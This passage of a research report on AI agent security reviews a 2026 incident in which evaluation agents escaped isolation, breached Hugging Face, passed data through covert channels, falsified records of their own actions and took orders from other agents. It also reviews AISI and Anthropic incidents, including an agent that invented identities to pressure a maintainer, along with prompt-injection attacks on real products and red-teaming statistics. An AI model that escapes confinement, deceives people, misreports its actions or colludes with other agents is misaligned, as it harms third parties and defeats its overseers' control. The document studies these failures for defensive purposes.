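The agents were also wrong about how they would be scored. Most already had an answer they could have submitted, but some had read public material about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of further intrusion gained them nothing. METR gives this mistake more weight than OpenAI does, concluding that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. If METR is right, neither hiding the answers better nor repairing the real scorer would have removed the motive, because the agents were trying to pass a check that the scorer didn't make.

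The second pattern is persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join in. Yang and colleagues saw a mild form of this in ToolPrivBench, where agents switched to more powerful tools after a few lost connections. Persistence is hard to train away because customers pay for it. An agent may also have trouble distinguishing a task that nobody can solve from one that needs another hour.

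The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they found ways to leave notes for each other in shared infrastructure. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the training run that OpenAI examined, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. By pooling what they found, the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone. A test of one isolated agent would have missed this behaviour, which researchers have since begun to study in experiments on groups of agents.

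The fourth pattern, agents taking on goals from other agents, does not fit neatly under one of the four causes. One agent had noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside its task, but when another agent gave it a go-ahead and a deadline, it treated that as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection because text from a source with no authority changed what the agent did, but here the source was another of OpenAI's own agents. Misaligned objectives in some agents therefore led to the manipulation of others. Other agents read the same messages, wrote that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

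Much of this diagnosis rests on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, and some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

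### The same model in a different setup

OpenAI's diagnosis also includes a factor outside the model, which is that the tests ran without the safety filters, system prompts and automatic review that protect its products. OpenAI left out the filters deliberately, because testers can't measure how capable a model is if it keeps refusing. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can raise an alarm without changing the test. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

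After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Such attempts could be more than 100 times less frequent with the production setup, meaning the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, than with the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. The blog post attributes the result to ChatGPT's setup, while the report's fuller description names the setup for Codex, the company's coding agent.

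This result fits Vishwarupe and colleagues' account of deployed behaviour well, because changing the scaffolding around the same model was enough to change its behaviour by a factor of a hundred. The likelihood that a model will attack other systems therefore depends on its setup, and a developer who reports a figure should also report the setup. A bad score under a bare prompt may reveal little about the product that customers use, and a good score in the product is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a research environment.

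The model's training also matters. A system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it, and the models in FORTIS often ignored written limits. Some of the hundredfold difference must therefore come from how OpenAI trained its model, and another model might respond less to the same prompt.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little. OpenAI published the ratio but not the underlying rates. If, hypothetically, 10% of runs tried to compromise infrastructure with the bare prompt and 0.1% did with the production setup, 10,000 independent runs with the production setup would still produce about ten attempts. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. Once agents can share what they find, one agent's success may let many others succeed. It is a larger question whether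 the failed isolation counts against system-level measures in general, but several of the measures that OpenAI relies on in its products were absent in these experiments.

### Early signs and repairs

OpenAI had warnings from late May, when an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message channel. In late June, a security alert led responders to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that it didn't need to stop. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage that the agents had caused, closed the weaknesses it knew of and allowed the evaluations to resume. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message channel or understand its significance, and within days agents had found another way out.

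The July repair made sense for an ordinary security fault, which is usually resolved once the vulnerability is fixed. But these agents had learned to look for vulnerabilities, which was a problem for alignment researchers. OpenAI made a similar admission about the breach as a whole in September. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* stated that the company first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, and only later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

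The work OpenAI announced in August covers both fields. On the security side, OpenAI is moving risky workloads into more isolated environments with two independent layers of network control, and continually testing the isolation with its own models. Monitors must now read the reasoning in all training and evaluation that gives tools to models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the incident. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who may stop or restart a run.

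The alignment work follows the four patterns fairly closely. New graders assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward it for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Other training teaches models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and to stay within their original task and permissions when they find exposed passwords or when other agents try to persuade them to go further. OpenAI will also run alignment evaluations on models that it uses only internally. Much of this was still in development in August. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

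In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the plan with some good practical measures but objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The technical report does describe the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Two other disclosures from the same summer make that description harder to accept.

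### Anthropic's tests and the UK government's

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents. In each, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's live systems. All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for Anthropic.

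Anthropic's incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the environment was configured in a way that left the internet open, so the models didn't have to break out. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believes this may attack a real company while trying to do exactly what it was asked, so the first mistake was human. Better training might teach a model to notice that its target is real, but the obvious remedy is to check the configuration. The earliest incidents dated from April, and two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

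The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of its own on 28 July. It had given agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cyber filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

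Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. AISI's list of contributing causes overlaps with OpenAI's. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Impossible tasks are only part of the explanation, because the same behaviour appeared in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

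Two of AISI's caveats make it difficult to assign the case to one of the four causes. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people on the open internet, because the testers had assumed that alignment training made this instruction unnecessary. AISI can't yet tell whether the agent thought the people it deceived were real. If it took them for part of the exercise, its mistake resembles Claude's. General network monitoring raised the alert, and AISI's security team ended all the runs within an hour. The institute is now adding monitors that watch each evaluation as it runs. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to investigate with AISI, and that OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had violated the rules on internet access.

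### The European Commission and internal testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of the most capable models. In October, its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

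By 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

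The Act exempts research, so some lawyers argue that it does not cover either incident, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. In August, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may also not cover the model OpenAI mainly blames for its incident, since that model was for internal use only. If the lawyers are right, the Act's duties would apply to a model in its production setup but not in the internal tests where OpenAI had left out the production safeguards.

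## The case for treating the model as untrusted

A rule against sending October's payment list outside the firm would have stopped the office assistant's misdirected email, whether an attacker, a mix-up or a misaligned objective caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general case for such rules, arguing that developers should treat the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The paper first appeared in May 2026. Its authors, who include researchers at Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and the security-testing company Gray Swan, have since revised it to discuss the Hugging Face incident.

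### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee how a model will behave once a determined adversary controls part of what it reads. The evidence is largely historical. Researchers proposed many ways to stop altered images from fooling image-recognition models, and other researchers repeatedly got round them. According to the paper, attackers have also got round defences that train language models to ignore planted instructions, with little extra effort. Based on this experience, the paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences of this type, though nobody has proved it.

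Computer security offers a way to use an undependable model safely, because engineers have long built dependable systems out of undependable parts. An operating system treats the programs it runs as untrusted. A program must request access to a file, and the operating system applies the same rule whether the program is sound, faulty or malicious. An agent's model is similar, since it can only request actions that other software carries out.

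The paper concludes that protections must hold whatever the model does. They belong in the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. For an agent, these include the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and a reference monitor, which checks every request against the policy before the system carries it out. The model stays outside the trusted computing base, as do most tools and everything they return.

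The paper treats the model as untrusted without assuming either that it is misaligned or that it isn't. It accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on other defences, but it requires the trusted parts to withstand a model that attacks them, just as an operating system must withstand any request from a hostile program.

The comparison with operating systems is imperfect. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's job changes with every request, and the user describes it in ordinary language. The paper acknowledges this difference, and several of its open research problems come from it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but it leaves open how much protection the rest of the system can provide.

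### Five principles from ordinary computing

The paper takes five principles from computer security. One is least privilege, which would limit the office assistant to the one mailbox it needs for the invoices. Similarly, a weather app on a phone can't open a banking app's files, so a flaw in the weather app doesn't expose the bank account.

The trusted core must also resist tampering, because a program that can rewrite the rules isn't bound by them. Many laptops check a cryptographic signature when they start and do not load an altered operating system. An agent should likewise be unable to edit its own permission settings.

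Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for checking every request, so that none can bypass the monitor. A shared drive fails this requirement if it hides a confidential folder from the menu but opens it for anyone with the link. The office assistant would fail it if the deployer blocked outgoing mail but forgot that calendar invitations also carry text to outsiders.

Secure information flow concerns what happens to data after somebody has legitimately read it. Some company phones, for example, let employees read work email but stop them from pasting it into personal apps. The office assistant may need to read the payment list and write to suppliers. Each permission is reasonable by itself, so the rule has to govern which data from the list can go into those messages.

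The last principle is to allow for human error. Users approve requests they don't understand, administrators set rules too loosely, and developers write faulty checks. A browser that blocks a known malicious download without asking the user protects the many people who would have clicked "yes".

### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the principles to review eleven attacks on real agents and related tools. Planted content steered the model in all of them. The paper's summary marks secure information flow as violated in every case, so the table lists only the other principles.

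| Product | What the attack achieved | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant | Leaked emails and other private data | Least privilege, checking every request |
| Devin, a coding agent (first attack) | Opened the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin (second attack) | Leaked stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a code editor | Leaked project secrets and login credentials | Least privilege |
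| Claude Code, a coding agent | Leaked access keys | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer's screen | Ran the attacker's commands | Least privilege, allowing for human error |
| ChatGPT's memory feature | Copied the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | Ran unauthorised code on the developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Took over a user's account | Checking every request |
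| Command-line tools built on language models | Took control of the user's terminal | Checking every request |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Leaked personal details | Allowing for human error |

By this count, six attacks violated least privilege, three got past incomplete checking, two tampered with something the system trusted, and two involved human error. The counts are rough because the paper's case descriptions don't always match its summary. For instance, the descriptions also list least privilege as violated in the ChatGPT memory attack, and they add tamper resistance and incomplete checking for the Cursor attack.

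The unanimous result for secure information flow is less informative than it looks, because the paper applies the principle both to private data leaving the system and to outside instructions entering it, and almost any successful prompt injection involves at least one of these. The sample is also narrow. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, which the paper lists among its affiliations. The collection shows what a skilled attacker could do to a range of products, but not which failures are most common.

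Some of the attacks had fairly simple remedies. Amp could change the file that held its own permissions, and the paper recommends preventing the agent from editing that file. Other attacks are harder to stop. For the Copilot leak, the paper suggests filtering the assistant's output and requiring human approval for access to sensitive data, but it says these steps give only incomplete guarantees, partly because nobody can list every safe web address. Claude Code already required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but the attack used one that its developers had exempted by mistake. These cases are evidence that the systems around models are often badly protected, and they also show that protections outside the model fail when their builders overlook something.

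### How often attackers succeed

Gray Swan ran a large public competition that tested the claim that models can't reliably resist a determined adversary. Participants red-teamed agents (attacked them to find weaknesses) by trying to hijack them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Gray Swan designed the scenarios with AISI and several AI developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that participants hijacked every model at least once.

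In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the 13 models was a larger version of the Meta SecAlign model that Li and Zhao tested.

The rate per attempt looks much less reassuring given that at least one attack worked in 13 of 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. Attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 then succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time.

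Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates average over all participants, and a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average is not an upper bound on what the best attackers could do.

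Those models date from 2025, and their successors appear much more resistant to the same attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that less than 1% of attacks reused from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. To test whether developers had solved the problem, the Google DeepMind team ran automated attackers that could adjust their attempts, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 simulated scenarios. The attackers tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, so the test measured whether a model keeps to its user's instructions rather than whether it recognises danger.

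The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all attempts in 66%. Attacks almost always succeeded against three open-weight models, which anyone can download. These three also appear in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI developer Reflection tested its own model, Beam, and ten others against one fixed attack message.

| Model | Fixed attack: successful attempts in two tests | Adaptive attack: scenarios broken within 150 tries | Adaptive attack: scenarios broken within 320 tries |
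|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not tested | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% and 0.2% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% and 0.0% | 99% | 99% |

The two experiments used different scenarios, and the models may be more likely to follow a harmless instruction than a harmful one. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because Reflection counted attempts and Google DeepMind counted scenarios. But repetition alone would not explain the difference. At 0.1% per attempt, 320 independent attempts would break only about 27% of scenarios, so an attacker who adapts, or a goal that raises no suspicion, must make a large difference. A developer who published only the figures for the fixed attack would seriously mislead customers.

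Another result from Kurakin and colleagues bears on the claim that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three earlier Gemini models in every scenario for 150 tries, but its resistance fell to 87% when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. The defending model was the same in both cases, so its perfect score had depended on which model was attacking. The result also weakens the statement in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that attackers succeed without much more effort. Against the best defender, they now need a very capable model, and the one in this experiment ran without the safety filters that a paying customer would face.

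Google DeepMind also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test, it left the commercial service's defences on, and an automated attacker still broke 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries. The defending model was the older Gemini 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind didn't run the same test without the defences, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

Results from other developers also depend heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's summary of the test results in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and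 Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks typed into the chat, but failed more often against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would normally reach an agent.

### A low rate and a guarantee

Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the competition. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n.

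| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

An email costs almost nothing to send, so an attacker can try a thousand times. But real attempts aren't independent, and a calculation that assumes they are can overstate or understate the risk. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded independently with a probability of 17.8%, the attacker would have had a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts. The published rate was still slightly below 79% after 200 attempts. Some situations must be far harder to exploit than others, and calculating from the average overstates the risk in those.

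The calculation can also understate the danger, because an attacker learns from failures. Attacks on different customers aren't independent either. A planted message that works on one firm's assistant will probably work on many others that use the same model and software. A rate of 0.5% might therefore mean a few scattered losses, or no losses for months and then a great many in one week.

If the office assistant has no means of sending anything outside the firm, the probability that it emails the payment list to a stranger is zero, however many times an attacker tries and however persuasive the attacker is. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, such a guarantee requires a suitable policy, trusted parts that work correctly, and checks that cover every route.

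A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash resisted all 949 attempts in one of Reflection's tests. If the attempts were independent, a true attack success rate of about 0.3% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. The test also covered only one attack message, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* itself warns that zero observed successes do not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks.

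Lower attack success rates still have practical value. An attacker who needs hundreds of failed attempts may give up, or may be noticed if anyone is watching. Participants in Gray Swan's competition did not run the risk of being noticed. A deployer who combines a resistant model with good monitoring may prevent most attacks, even without a guarantee.

### Objections and replies

Model-level measures can be effective and easy to add, and if models keep improving, developers may not need outside enforcement. In Reflection's tests, the system prompt included a short policy of treating tool results as data and ignoring any instructions in them. For one model, Inkling 1T, this cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 43.4% to 1.1% without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks, but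 argues that they have two weaknesses when used alone. The model has to work out what the user authorised from ambiguous language, and its behaviour can change from one run to the next or with small changes to the input, whereas a reference monitor applies the same rule every time.

The point about changing behaviour is the stronger one, and the experiments with adaptive attackers support it. Ambiguous language is also a problem for whoever writes the policy. The paper also doubts that a second model can reliably guard the first, because attackers can design inputs that get past both. It favours having models interpret and plan while independent software authorises protected actions. Claude Code already works partly like this, since it combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and optional operating-system isolation. Some developers have long accepted that training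 has limits. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that even after training against attacks, "no model is completely immune", and recommended several layers of protection.

The opposite objection is that outside protections won't hold either, because a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The Hugging Face incident is the obvious example. The paper argues that the incident doesn't show that confinement is bound to fail, because the confinement there did not follow the principles. A shared service for software packages could make internet requests on the agents' behalf, so the system didn't check every request. The service also let supposedly separate agents exchange information and gave them much wider network access than fetching packages required.

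That is true, but one can describe almost any escape afterwards as a failure to apply some principle. If confinement works only when engineers apply every principle correctly to every shared service, many organisations won't achieve it, and the paper admits that this is difficult. The paper is more convincing on how engineers can improve a system over time. They can explain an explicit policy's decisions by citing its rules and check the policy against a specification. If they narrow the set of permitted actions and enforcement keeps working, everything they had already forbidden stays forbidden. Retraining a model gives no such assurance, since defence training in Li and Zhao's experiment made Llama 3 refuse fewer harmful requests.

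Narrowing permissions after each discovery may not be enough against an agent that keeps searching, as OpenAI found after its July repairs. More capable models will presumably search better, and the paper doesn't show that defenders will stay ahead. Defenders may also benefit from these models, which can look for flaws in the confinement before an agent runs inside it.

Outside checks also make agents less useful. An assistant that can't send mail can't ask the heating engineer for a missing invoice, and one that has to label all outside text as untrusted may be unable to follow a supplier's sensible payment instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges this drawback, along with the extra engineering work and slower operation. It rejects asking users to confirm every new page as a defence against the attack on ChatGPT Operator, because users may lack the expertise or patience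 to judge them. Its main answer is to allow controlled exceptions, in which an authorised person or rule releases particular information or accepts a particular outside source for a stated purpose.

The paper doesn't measure these drawbacks, so it can't show whether the protection justifies them. They are probably small for narrow, repetitive work such as collecting invoices, because the deployer can predict what the agent will need. They could be large for open-ended work, such as researching a new supplier. Model-level defences have drawbacks too. In Li and Zhao's tests, defence training made small models fail harmless tasks. A fair comparison would measure completed tasks and successful attacks for both kinds of defence on the same work.

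The hardest objection is that the policy may not say what the user meant. A colleague would understand "Don't share anything sensitive", but software can't enforce it until somebody defines "sensitive" for the firm's files. A language model could translate the manager's words into precise rules for each task, but then the trusted core would depend on the kind of component that is supposed to be untrusted, and the monitor would enforce any mistakes in the translation. The paper calls for translation methods that come with some check on their correctness, and treats this as an open research problem.

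Until such methods exist, deployers can rely most on rules that need little interpretation. A cap on payments, a ban on deleting files and a fixed list of recipients mean the same thing whatever the manager had in mind. These rules limit the damage from a misunderstanding but do little to prevent one, so an assistant with a $500 payment cap can still pay the wrong supplier up to $500.

### What the argument leaves to alignment research

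*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its position to the agent's action boundary. It doesn't try to eliminate flattery, false statements or deception in models, and it sets aside broader questions of existential risk. All eleven attacks in its review came from outsiders, so apart from its discussion of the Hugging Face incident, it has little evidence about how well the principles work when the problem starts inside the model.

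Permitted actions can also do harm. Google DeepMind (2026) examined a million coding-agent tasks and classified the events that its monitoring flagged. Most did not come from attacks, and Google DeepMind attributes many of them to agents that misread a request or were too eager to achieve the user's goal. That finding may understate attacks, since a monitor can miss concealed ones, and coding agents may read less hostile material than an assistant that opens strangers' email. Still, it suggests that a company that protected its agents only against outsiders would leave many everyday problems unsolved. Rules enforced outside the model could prevent only some of these problems, such as accidental deletion of files unrelated to the task.

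Deception is especially hard to guard against because much of it requires no prohibited action. If the office assistant fails to find an invoice but reports that the folder is complete, the report breaks no rule that a reference monitor enforces. The manager may then pay the wrong total or miss a deadline. A deceptive agent could also weaken the human approvals that many outside protections rely on. Software can show the manager the true address a file is going to, but the model usually supplies the explanation of why the file should go there. In the competition, most of the successful attacks left no trace in the agent's final reply, so a user who relied on that reply would have had no reason to object.

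Alignment also affects how much the outer defences have to withstand. An agent that treats each refusal as an obstacle will try every service it can reach, as OpenAI's agents did, and needs only one that nobody thought to check. If an agent instead reports the first refusal and stops, the monitor has only one request to handle.

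## Research problems in securing a single agent

Enforcing rules outside the model requires parts that nobody yet knows how to build, such as a reliable way to turn an office manager's wishes into rules. Four research agendas list what is missing. In June 2025, Nichols and colleagues organised theirs under three "pillars": protecting agents from outside attackers, protecting the assets and goals that users entrust to agents, and protecting everyone else from agents built to do harm. In December 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues set out six problems drawn from computer security. The Frontier Model Forum ended its June 2026 brief with a list of open questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July, sets out the priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries for AI safety research as a whole, and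 has a companion report on agents.

### Separating instructions from data

Ordinary computers once had a problem much like prompt injection. An attacker could send a program code disguised as data, and the machine would run it. Processors now let the operating system mark each region of memory as writable or executable but never both, so code that arrives as data can't run. Databases have a similar protection, in which the programmer fixes the command in advance and a user's input can only supply values for it. Attackers found ways around the memory protection by misusing code already in memory, but it still made a whole class of attacks much harder.

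A language model processes the manager's request and the supplier's email together as one stream of tokens (word fragments), with no separate regions for instructions and data. Training the model to ignore instructions in text marked as data has not stopped persistent attackers. Images and audio make the problem harder because an attacker can adjust them in tiny steps until they get past a learned defence.

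A strict separation would also make agents less useful, because an agent has to read and follow documentation to use an unfamiliar web service. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to programs that load new code while they run. Browsers manage the risk of running such code by checking where each script came from and limiting what it can reach, so an advertiser's script can't read everything else on the page. Agents lack both protections, since the source of an instruction is hard to establish and limiting what it can affect inside the model is unreliable at best.

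Christodorescu and colleagues ask how to define the separation precisely and whether anyone can build a capable, affordable model that provably maintains it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also asks how such a model could still accept new instructions when it should. A convincing answer would need a guarantee that holds against attackers who know the defence, and evidence that the agent can still learn from documentation.

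Even that would not end prompt injection. A tool's description may include usage examples, and a model that obeys no planted instruction may still copy a poisoned example into its next request. Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, because a model that acts on data must produce output that reflects the data. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, a position paper from March written mostly by NVIDIA researchers, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent that has spotted a planted instruction in a document should go on using the rest of the document. They think that in many settings it probably shouldn't, but research on training models to ignore such instructions has not settled the question.

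### Turning a user's wishes into a policy that software can check

Unlike a phone app, an agent has no fixed code that a reviewer could read to see which permissions it needs. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers track bugs, tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. Because this policy depends on the user's request, nobody could have written it in advance.

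The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs to write anything. The system could erase the conversation and work out a new policy from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. If the system keeps the conversation, it has to work out the new policy from a context that includes untrusted text from the issue page.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives an exact standard for a correct policy. Let N be the natural-language source, such as the user's request, and P the formal policy. N and P must agree on what is authorised in every state the system can reach:

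for every reachable state s and action a, N permits a in s if and only if P permits a in s.

If P permits less than N, the agent can't finish its work. If P permits more, the agent can do something the user ruled out. No program can check this condition directly, because N is ambiguous and any automatic reading of it will sometimes be wrong. The paper therefore breaks the problem into three parts, each of them unsolved:

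- **Grounding:** somebody has to fix what the words in N refer to, such as which files count as sensitive and which websites count as trusted.
- **Checkability:** researchers need to find restricted forms of request or policy for which an automatic comparison is reliable enough to be useful.
- **Synthesis:** the method that produces P should come with a limit on how far P can depart from N, and should be able to revise P as the task develops.

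Existing systems can strictly enforce a formal policy, but when they derive one from natural language, they usually rely on a model's translation that nobody has validated. A known limit on translation errors would therefore be progress, even if some errors remained.

Researchers also have to decide where to enforce the policy. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about comment boxes can't be applied at that level. Enforcement in the operating system can cover files and network connections, but it can't distinguish a comment from a password change. The research system ceLLMate checks the messages that the browser sends to a website, because a click produces a recognisable request there. It relies on information from the website's operators, and generating its rules automatically from a user's words is still an open problem. Nichols and colleagues propose a shared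 classification of agent actions that would record whether each one costs money, reaches the outside world or is reversible. This would give policy writers a fixed vocabulary, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

### Granting authority when nobody knows what the task will need

Even a perfect translation of the request into a policy is not enough if the user doesn't know at the start what the task will involve. In one case from Xiang and colleagues, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing and to fix it. The agent discovers that the evidence is in a log on the live system, and it must read the log to learn which files need changing. A policy written at the start would either halt the work by not allowing access to the log, or grant access to nearly everything just in case.

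A fixed rule for a single tool can be both too strict and too loose. Xiang and colleagues consider a published rule for a tool that sends money, which requires, among other things, that the recipient come from the user's own message. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the payment details are only in an emailed invoice, the rule would block a legitimate payment. Another user might ask the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a named shop. The recipient satisfies the rule, but the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker could have planted a higher one.

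Permissions therefore have to change during the task. Under what the Frontier Model Forum calls adaptive least privilege, the system grants each permission only when the task requires it and withdraws it immediately afterwards. The Forum acknowledges that this would be awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. Nichols and colleagues regard some limits as ready to build, including expiry dates, caps on payments and a maximum number of emails. Many narrow systems already have such limits, but there is no general framework for agents. Users would like to let an agent use their bank account only for transactions that serve the task they set, but Nichols and colleagues know of no feasible way to do that.

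If an agent's permissions can change in response to what it finds, an attacker who controls some of what it finds can try to widen them. The central problem is telling legitimate changes from manipulated ones, and researchers disagree about whether a model should make that decision. Suppose a web service has closed and the agent proposes to use a new address. Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed rules can't establish whether the new address is a proper replacement or a new danger, so a learned model has to judge. They would show that model only a structured description of the proposed change, not the raw web page. They accept that this can't fully guarantee security, and aim to stop easy attacks and make the others harder.

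*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* rejects a model in this role because nobody can state precisely what it will allow. Christodorescu and colleagues suspect that provable defences built on a probabilistic component may be impossible, although they list the question as a long-term research problem. For an office assistant, the two positions are partly compatible, because the firm can enforce a payment cap with ordinary software and use a model only for changes that no fixed rule covers. But the attacker may still have influence through the structured description, since the new address in it may be one the attacker supplied. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* does not test its proposal, and a useful test would have to include attackers who know how the judging model works.

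### Tracking information through a model that mixes its inputs

A coding agent may need an access key to upload finished software to a particular server, and should send the key nowhere else. Information flow control enforces such limits by labelling data and tracking the labels as a program runs. This is feasible in ordinary software because it is clear which values each operation uses. If a program computes c = a + b, c takes the labels of both a and b. If it copies a into d, d takes only the label of a.

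A model reads its whole context together, and any part of it may affect any word of the output. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs:

L(output) = L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input n).

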